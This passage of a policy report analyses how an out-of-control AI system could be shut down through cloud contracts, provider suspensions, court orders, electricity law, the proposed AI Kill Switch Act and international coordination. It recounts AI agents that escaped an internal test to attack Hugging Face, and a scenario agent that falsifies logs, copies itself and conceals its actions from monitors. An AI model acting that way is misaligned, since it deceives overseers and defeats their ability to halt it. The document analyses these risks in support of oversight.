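- Force majeure, meaning an event beyond a party's control, prevents normal service.
- OpenAI asks for it under the contract's security standards.
- The contract's payment clause allows it.

Danger to outsiders is not one of the listed grounds for cutting off service. CoreWeave might argue that a runaway AI system counts as force majeure, but that would be an uncertain basis for an urgent decision. If OpenAI refused to act, CoreWeave's safest course under the contract would be to wait for a legal order. Even then, it would have to use its best efforts to restore service as soon as possible and, if the order came from law enforcement, help OpenAI challenge it on request. These duties would make it harder to keep the site shut down.

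OpenAI has good reason to want such terms, because a supplier that could suspend service at will could interrupt a training run to gain an advantage in a price dispute. But the contract also limits what CoreWeave can find out. CoreWeave has no "obligation (or right)" to examine OpenAI's data for legal problems, and OpenAI has up to 72 hours to report a security incident that affects CoreWeave's systems.

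The risk of abuse is greater when the provider competes with the customer. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, whose AI business competes with Anthropic. A customer would be foolish to accept a clause that let its rival shut it down on suspicion. If both sides named an independent organization in advance to confirm an emergency, the customer would have some protection, but the shutdown would take somewhat longer.

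A provider's power to cut off a customer also depends on who owns the site and equipment. A developer that owns its servers and power plant but leases the land depends on the landlord for very little, and the landlord's only remedy may be going to court to end the lease. In a joint venture, the partners' agreement may determine whether one owner can order a shutdown without the other. A developer that owns everything can halt its site without outside permission, but if it chooses not to, no provider can do so in its place.

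### Three customers cut off

Three well-known cases show how providers have used their rights to cut off customers. None involved an AI system out of control, and none of the companies has published exactly when it decided to act.

After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, AWS told the social network Parler that it would suspend its account. Over several weeks, AWS had alerted Parler to 98 posts that encouraged violence, and it had concluded that Parler could not police its users. AWS cut off all hosting late on January 10, after about 30 hours' notice. Parler's website and app went offline, but AWS preserved Parler's data so the company could move it elsewhere.

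Parler sued, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to correct any breach. On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal court in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore service. She found that the contract allowed AWS to suspend or terminate immediately in some circumstances, and that Parler had not denied violating it. The ruling helps a provider that acts on clear evidence, but it helps less when the customer denies that anything is wrong, and it was only preliminary. Parler later dropped the federal case and sued in a state court. It was back online with another host within about five weeks.

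Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of legal risk. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft cut the company off four days later. Employees lost access to their Outlook email and Teams accounts, but the refinery kept operating. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by July 30, before the court had ruled on the merits.

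Microsoft acted on the sanctions within four days, without an order from an Indian court. But the cutoff lasted only about eight days. A developer with good lawyers might get its service back just as quickly, while responders were still searching for copies of the model.

In the third case, the provider acted more slowly and much more selectively. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review on August 15. On September 25, 50 days after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He cited Microsoft's terms, which do not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other work with the ministry, including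 cybersecurity services, continued.

Microsoft said it relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's content. This respected the customer's privacy, but it meant journalists with inside sources learned about the use before Microsoft confirmed any of it. According to The Guardian, the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, weeks before Microsoft acted. A slow, public review gives a customer time to leave, and it might also give an AI system time to copy itself.

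### Who can give the order

Many technology companies put one person in charge of a serious outage. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a book by Google engineers, recommends naming an incident commander, who assigns the other roles, and letting only the operations team change the system, so that people don't undo one another's work. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting staff, publishes a similar guide in which the commander outranks everyone else on the call, whatever their normal job.

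This practice gives engineers authority to halt machines. Google's engineers, for example, decided to shut down the overheating equipment in the Netherlands. But everyone involved wanted to save the hardware and restore the service. An incident commander's authority over a failing system may not include the right to suspend a healthy service that a customer is paying for and wants to keep.

Less is public about who can make that decision. Google Cloud has a dedicated abuse team of engineers and security experts. Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide* says that suspension for a policy violation can be immediate if necessary. Neither company identifies who approves a suspension. AWS's trust and safety team sent the notice in the Parler case, and Microsoft's president announced the action against the Israeli unit, but neither fact shows who made the decision. None of the three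 large cloud companies appears to publish a rule on who may cut off one of its biggest customers at night.

Companies could settle this in advance by setting an amount the duty manager may spend in an emergency without approval. At 1.5 kW and $3 an hour per chip, halting one of the hypothetical developer's 15 MW sites costs $30,000 an hour in idle hardware. A $100,000 limit would let the manager keep the site off for more than three hours, long enough to wake an executive. Harm to other customers would need a separate limit, because money doesn't measure it well.

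### Asking the provider first

The main argument for relying on providers is speed. They already control the machines and have staff on duty, and their standard terms often let them act without going to court. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. A judge might issue an order quickly, but lawyers would first have to prepare the case, whereas a provider can begin with a phone call.

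A government that lacks the power to order a shutdown may still be able to request one. AWS can terminate a customer immediately to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities," which covers much more than legal orders. CoreWeave could not suspend OpenAI in response to a request alone, because their contract requires a binding demand. Requests may therefore work well against a small customer but poorly against a frontier developer.

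A provider can lose money by suspending a customer, but it could lose far more if it ignored a credible warning and its machines then helped cause a disaster. Under AWS's terms, the customer remains responsible for the charges that AWS bills during a suspension. Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, a suspension generally cancels the fees, unless it follows from a legal order and OpenAI's own breach is the sole cause. Suppose a company runs four of the hypothetical developer's leased sites and earns $120,000 an hour from them. If its contract cancelled fees as CoreWeave's does, a two-day suspension over a false alarm would cost it about $5.8 million, and it might also lose the customer.

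A provider has less reason to fear liability for suspending an ordinary customer, because the standard terms include liability caps and exclusions. It has much more reason when a contract forbids suspension, since it would be choosing to break that contract. Legislators could help by protecting providers from liability when they act in good faith on specified evidence, though too much protection would make it easier to cut off customers for commercial or political reasons.

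The most serious objection is that providers often don't know what their customers are running. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in July 2026, OpenAI had not realized that its own agents were responsible. A company that rented OpenAI the servers would probably have known even less. AWS promises not to access customers' content except to provide its services or comply with the law. Google Cloud reserves a broader right to review customers' data and applications when it investigates a possible violation, but it still needs a reason to investigate.

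In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, a hospital might tell a colocation owner that an attack was coming from one of the owner's tenants. The owner would call the tenant, whose falsified logs showed nothing unusual. It would have to weigh a customer's sincere denial against a stranger's complaint, and might reasonably ask for better evidence while the attack continued. Some providers will act, but if this owner is the only one that does and it runs four of the developer's sites, 405 of the developer's 465 MW will stay on.

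Voluntary action works best when the developer asks for it. Suppose that each of the three companies running the leased sites has a 95 percent chance of being technically able to halt them within an hour. If they have to act against the developer's wishes, suppose also that each has a 50 percent chance of having a clear contractual right and a 50 percent chance of getting internal permission in time. If all these chances are independent, the probability that all three companies act is

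$$(0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.5)^3 \approx 1\%$$

If the developer asks, the contract is no longer an obstacle, and permission might be 95 percent likely. The probability rises to

$$(0.95 \times 1 \times 0.95)^3 \approx 74\%$$

The inputs are invented, but the difference is large enough that a developer should arrange in advance how to make its own emergency requests. It could give each provider a short list of people who may order a halt, their telephone numbers and a way to verify their identities without relying on the developer's network. The contract could also require two of those people to approve a restart, so that an AI system with one stolen account could not cancel the halt.

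## Whether a government can order a shutdown

Some contracts, such as CoreWeave's with OpenAI, largely prevent a provider from shutting down a customer's machines against the customer's wishes unless there is a legal order. The unplugging argument therefore depends partly on whether a government can issue such an order in time. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the only way to stop an escaped AI system were to cut its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law" in the United States.

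Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the AI agent, backup power that keeps the site running, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Congress could settle the legal questions with a new law, but responders would still have to find the right building and deal with its generators. Colgan and colleagues consider current policy proposals insufficient because the proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

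### Why electricity law is a poor fit

Heatmap's *Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, and that they treat an emergency at such a site as local. An AI system could harm people thousands of miles away while its building and the surrounding grid worked normally.

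The main federal emergency power over electricity, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is poorly suited to shutting down data centers. It lets the Secretary of Energy compel companies to generate electricity or connect their facilities. The Department of Energy's regulations define an emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity. An AI emergency may involve no shortage, and responders would want to disconnect a site rather than connect one.

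A federal appeals court has also limited this power. *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), by the law firm Benesch, describes a ruling that vacated an order to keep Michigan's J.H. Campbell coal plant running. The court held that section 202(c) is a narrow, last-resort power for immediate threats to the grid's reliability. Benesch adds that courts will now judge for themselves whether an emergency exists.

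A legally doubtful order can still have practical effects. The department has issued more than 40 orders and extensions since May 2025 to delay plant closures, many of them before the Campbell ruling. A utility might likewise obey a doubtful order to disconnect a data center and dispute it later. But the data center is the utility's customer and could sue, so the utility's lawyers might advise it to wait for a court ruling. Colgan and colleagues' conclusion is therefore stronger as a statement about what officials can lawfully compel than as a prediction of what a utility would do if the energy secretary called during an attack.

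Disconnecting the network would be less drastic, but the legal authority for it is also uncertain. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. A rogue commercial AI agent might not justify such a proclamation, and a data center full of AI chips might not count as a communications facility.

### Going to court

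Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route if private companies do not act voluntarily. A judge can order the data center's operator to shut it down, and the operator controls the generators and batteries as well as the grid connection. The judge does not need a statute written for AI, as long as the lawyers can find a legal claim that fits.

In a federal court, an urgent case would probably go like this:

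1. Investigators prepare sworn evidence that the harm is coming from machines the operator controls.
2. Lawyers choose a defendant and a legal claim.
3. They ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. The judge can grant it without hearing the other side if specific facts show that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury.
4. Someone delivers the order to the operator.
5. The operator's staff carry it out. If the operator refuses, the judge can hold it in contempt of court and impose fines or jail.

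The second step could be hard. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, targets people who intentionally break into computers. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the firm that deployed the agent does not know about the attack because it has seen only falsified logs, and nobody can sue the agent. Lawyers might instead argue that the firm was negligent or had created a public nuisance. They could also rely on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts order third parties to help carry out other court orders. Any of these claims might work, but lawyers would have to choose among them under pressure and without a close precedent.

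The nearest precedent is from April 2011, when a federal court in Connecticut let the government replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop the malware. The court could authorize the stop command because criminals ran the network and nobody came forward to defend it. Investigators had also identified the control servers before going to court.

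A company that contests an order can delay it for weeks. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge relied on the All Writs Act to order Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government withdrew its request 41 days later because it had found another way to unlock the phone. No court settled whether Apple had to comply. A cloud company would probably be more cooperative during an attack on hospitals, but a developer might dispute that its model was responsible.

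Suppose investigators already know which building to shut down, lawyers need six hours to prepare the evidence, a judge takes one hour to read it, and delivery takes another hour. The order then arrives after eight hours. That is much slower than phoning a willing provider, but faster than cutting the grid supply to a leased site and waiting for its 12 hours of diesel to run out. The order can also require the operator to stop the generators.

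A temporary restraining order granted without notice normally expires within 14 days, though the judge can extend it. The time limit protects the company from an open-ended shutdown based on one side's evidence. It also gives the government a deadline for showing that a restart would be dangerous, and responders might still be searching for copies of the model when that deadline arrives.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

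The US government has some power over frontier developers even without a law on AI shutdowns. Congress had not passed such a law when a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable its Mythos and Fable models for all users in June 2026.

Export controls limit which foreign countries and foreign nationals may receive a technology, and they can apply to foreigners inside the United States. A company that cannot reliably separate foreign users from American ones may have to cut off everyone to comply with an export order.

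Cutting off users leaves the developer's servers on, and they may still be running copies of the model for its own researchers. It would help if customers' agents were causing the harm, but would do little about agents that a developer runs internally, like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The directive also depended on the developer being able and willing to comply. To disable its own service, a developer only has to change systems it already controls. But an export-control order to the developer would not stop an agent running on servers the developer could not reach.

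### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is a US House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require certain companies to maintain the ability to shut down their AI systems. It would also explicitly empower the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to order those shutdowns. Congress was still considering the bill in November 2026, according to Kyler's newspaper column *Legislation to control AI is promising* (2026).

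The bill applies to a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates a "covered technology" or a system that includes one.
- It makes that technology available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. At $3 per chip per hour, that is about 33 million chip-hours. The hypothetical developer's campus, with 200,000 chips, would pass the threshold after a week of training. If cloud prices halved, it would take two weeks, so falling prices could let a developer use more computing before the bill applies. The secretary would update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming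 law and every year after.

These conditions fit AI companies much better than they fit the companies that supply their buildings and electricity. The table shows how the bill's definitions apply to several types of company.

| Company | Does the bill apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer selling access to its models | Yes | It meets all three conditions |
| Cloud company selling access to another developer's model | Probably, if its revenue is high enough | It operates the model and offers it to others |
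| Mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario | Probably not | Its AI revenue is likely to be below $500 million |
| Neocloud renting out whole servers | Probably not | Its customer operates the model |
| Colocation owner or utility | No, unless it also sells AI services | It supplies only space or power |

The bill's omission of companies that supply computing matters most when the developer cannot act. A neocloud with a contract like CoreWeave's could suspend a customer if a regulator issued a binding demand, but the bill would not normally let the secretary issue one to the neocloud. Congress could fix this by extending the order to companies that supply the computing, which would also make the bill relevant to Colgan and colleagues' scenario.

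### What would trigger an order

The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the technology down;
- unintended conduct by the technology that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and
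- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of loss of control include an AI system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its safety restrictions without permission, or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. Only the type of incident involving deaths or economic damage requires actual harm. If the bill covered the firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent's falsified logs would probably count as concealment, so an official could act before losses reached $100 million.

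The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Developers need to provoke bad behavior in tests without risking a federal order. But the July attack on Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test. OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied, and the government could have replied that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. The bill does not define "other structured testing," so it is unclear who would have been right. It would be better to exclude only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

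An official also has to find out about an incident, and the bill gives a company up to 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's staff received their first alert about the evaluation on June 27. Even if that alert had counted as awareness of a covered incident, OpenAI could have waited until July 12, during the attack, to report it. Fifteen days is reasonable for a written investigation, but officials need a first warning within hours to use an emergency power.

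### From order to compliance

The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but neither could veto it. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could require the company to stop running the model, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The secretary would have to verify compliance through an audit, remote data, an inspection or other forensic work.

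These duties address two problems that responders had after the July attack. Preserving the weights keeps evidence that investigators need, and an outside check might find a copy that the company overlooked. Colgan and colleagues' complaint that proposals neglect implementation is therefore only partly fair to this bill, which requires companies to build shutdown tools. The complaint is much fairer when applied to the power supply, because the bill does not cover breakers, generators or the companies that control them.

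The bill also sets no maximum time for carrying out a shutdown, though the secretary could put a deadline in the order or in the rules. Texas, by contrast, gave Crusoe Load Two 30 minutes to leave the grid.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and it must keep obeying the order in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within another five days, the request is considered refused. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order if it files within 60 days. If the hypothetical developer halted all twelve sites for the full seven days, its idle chips would cost about $156 million.

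The fines may be too low to make a large company comply. They can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. Halting the hypothetical developer's 465 MW costs $22.3 million a day in idle chips, slightly more than the maximum fine. The developer could reduce that cost by running other models on the chips, and it would have further reasons to obey, including its reputation and possible lawsuits. A developer with a much larger fleet might still find the fine cheaper than a full shutdown.

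The secretary can impose a fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing, so a fine would not stop a model that night. If a company defied an order under the bill, the secretary could ask the attorney general to take the company to federal district court. The order would give the government's lawyers a much clearer claim than they have now, but they would still depend on a judge to enforce it.

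Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company that overlooked a running copy of its model, as OpenAI did in July, might avoid any penalty. That seems fair for an honest mistake, but the clause gives companies less reason to test in advance whether their shutdown tools reach every copy.

### Other proposals and powers

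Kyler lists several other federal proposals that were pending in November 2026. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan (a Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (a Republican), is the closest to the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the government halt the deployment of higher-risk models, require reports of critical safety incidents, and override certain state laws. The table compares the main proposals with two measures outside Congress.

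| Measure | Main effect | Emergency order to halt a model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown tools and federal orders to use them | Yes | Before Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency, incident reports and limits on deployment | It could halt deployment | Before Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced development | No, a general ban and pause | Before Congress |
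| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal standards for tracking and controlling AI agents | No | Before Congress |
| California's expert panel | Advice on measures including a kill switch | No | Set up in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose AI models | The European Commission can require withdrawal | In force |

Where incidents are reported could affect how fast a shutdown order arrives. The FRONTIER Act and a separate incident-reporting bill that Moran is advancing would send reports to the Commerce Department, while the AI Kill Switch Act would send them to Homeland Security. If Congress passed all three, the first report of an incident might go to a department that can't order a shutdown. A shared 24-hour reporting desk would avoid this problem.

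OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a state shutdown law could bind several leading developers even without a federal law. The governor's panel can only advise, so the legislature would have to create the power to order a shutdown. A federal law like the FRONTIER Act might then override it.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article calls this a request, but since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

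The European procedure is better suited to withdrawing a dangerous product than to stopping an attack in progress. The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer its own commitments. Withdrawal concerns the model's availability on the European market, so a provider could comply by cutting off European customers while copies kept running elsewhere. The Act also largely exempts research on models that have not yet reached the market.

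### Objections to a government kill switch

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* collects several objections, mostly from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately to solve a cyber intrusion. The evidence from July 2026 partly supports him. Hugging Face disclosed the attack only after it was over, and OpenAI took another four days to connect the intrusion to its own agents. Officials could have sent the right order during the attack only if OpenAI had understood and reported the earlier alerts.

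This objection is weaker for slower incidents. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the agent spreads over several weeks, which would give an official time to identify the developer and issue an order. Lieu mainly argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority and a process for shutting down rogue models. A clear process would save time in a slow incident like this one, even if it could not prevent the first few break-ins.

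Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident." The bill's text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its role. Lieu's office therefore had a draft before the incident became public, though the news may well have won the bill more supporters.

Misuse is a more serious concern. Thierer argues that a mandated kill switch over an information technology is extraordinarily dangerous if someone abuses it, and he raises the First Amendment's protection of free speech. For example, an official might shut down a model because its answers embarrassed the government, then claim that it had pursued an unintended goal. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch," which its supporters abandoned partly because such concentrated power could threaten speech and create a single point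 of failure.

The bill's safeguards would mostly apply after a shutdown. The company can go to court, and the secretary has to send Congress a report explaining the order. But the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiration date for the order, and it exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws. A better arrangement would let the secretary order an immediate halt that lapsed after three days unless a judge extended it. Responders could still act without delay, but the secretary would soon need evidence that could persuade a judge to extend a politically motivated order.

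The definitions make misuse easier. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act identifies who would decide and describes the software actions fairly well, but it is much less clear about the justification. For example, a customer-service chatbot that offered refunds against its instructions might be pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. The secretary could then claim to have a covered incident, even though nobody would need a federal shutdown for that and the requirement of proportionality should rule one out.

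Adding a threshold for expected harm would narrow the trigger, but if Congress set it too high, officials might have to wait until people had died before acting. The bill could require credible evidence that a system was likely to cause serious harm soon, with a lower standard for suspending one account than for shutting down a whole model. The bill's instructions for writing the rules already include graduated measures, but the bill does not require them in an emergency order.

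A shutdown could also disrupt hospitals or other services that rely on the model. The secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, which could require companies to move important users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Using an earlier version is a good way to limit the harm if the danger comes from new capabilities, but it would be unsafe if that version had the same flaw or if an intruder had gained control of the company's servers.

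Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety," in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop there. Whether this happens would depend on what the minimum measures. A company whose shutdown button failed to reach forgotten copies could pass an inspection of its paperwork, but would find it much harder to pass an unannounced drill in which inspectors hid a test copy in a rarely used region and timed how long the company took to stop it.

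Thierer's last objection is that American rules could put American developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Reason compares AI with commercial drones, an industry it says the United States held back with years of approvals and paperwork. The comparison is imperfect, because the AI Kill Switch Act does not require companies to get permission before releasing a model, and its revenue threshold exempts small companies. Its definitions also make no exception for foreign developers. But Thierer is right that American law does not govern systems run abroad, and an order would be very hard to enforce against a company with no American staff or assets.

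Kyler supports regulation but questions whether safeguards like these could work at all, given the evidence that advanced AI systems can deceive people. A legal power to order a shutdown can shorten the time between someone noticing the danger and a company having to act, but it does not solve the problem of deception.

### Five countries

The hypothetical developer leases sites in five countries. Suppose it is American, with the 300 MW campus and three leased sites in the United States and two leased sites in each of the other four countries. An order to the developer could affect more sites than an order directed at any one building, because the developer can send one stop command to all twelve. If the developer has lost control of the software, each government has to deal with the sites in its own territory.

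| Orders that succeed | Capacity left | Possible copies at 12 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| US order to the developer, whose stop command works everywhere | 0 MW | 0 |
| US orders to the American sites only | 120 MW | 10,000 |
| Orders to sites in the United States and three other countries | 30 MW | 2,500 |
| Orders to sites in all five countries | 0 MW | 0 |

The United States could halt 74 percent of the capacity by itself, while each of the other four countries could halt only 6 percent. A country whose hospitals were under attack from this model might therefore have to persuade the US government, which would be more aware of the cost to an American company than of the harm abroad.

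The American government would have the reverse problem with the foreign sites. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary investigate abroad where applicable law allows, but would not authorize American officials to enter a foreign data center and open its breakers. Those officials could press the American developer to ask its landlords to shut the sites down. A landlord might agree, or it might hesitate for fear of a legal claim from a local customer with servers in the same hall.

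Each government would also work under its own emergency law. In the United Kingdom, ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and Parliament has to approve them within seven days of receiving them. The power is broad and could probably cover a data center, but lawyers would first have to agree that the evidence met the legal test. Another country might have to go first to a court or its electricity regulator.

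The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires each member country to keep a contact point that other governments can reach 24 hours a day, seven days a week. These contacts handle urgent international requests to preserve data, collect evidence and locate suspects. The treaty does not list shutting down a data center among their tasks. A contact could quickly pass on a shutdown request, but someone in the contact's own country would need the legal power to carry it out.
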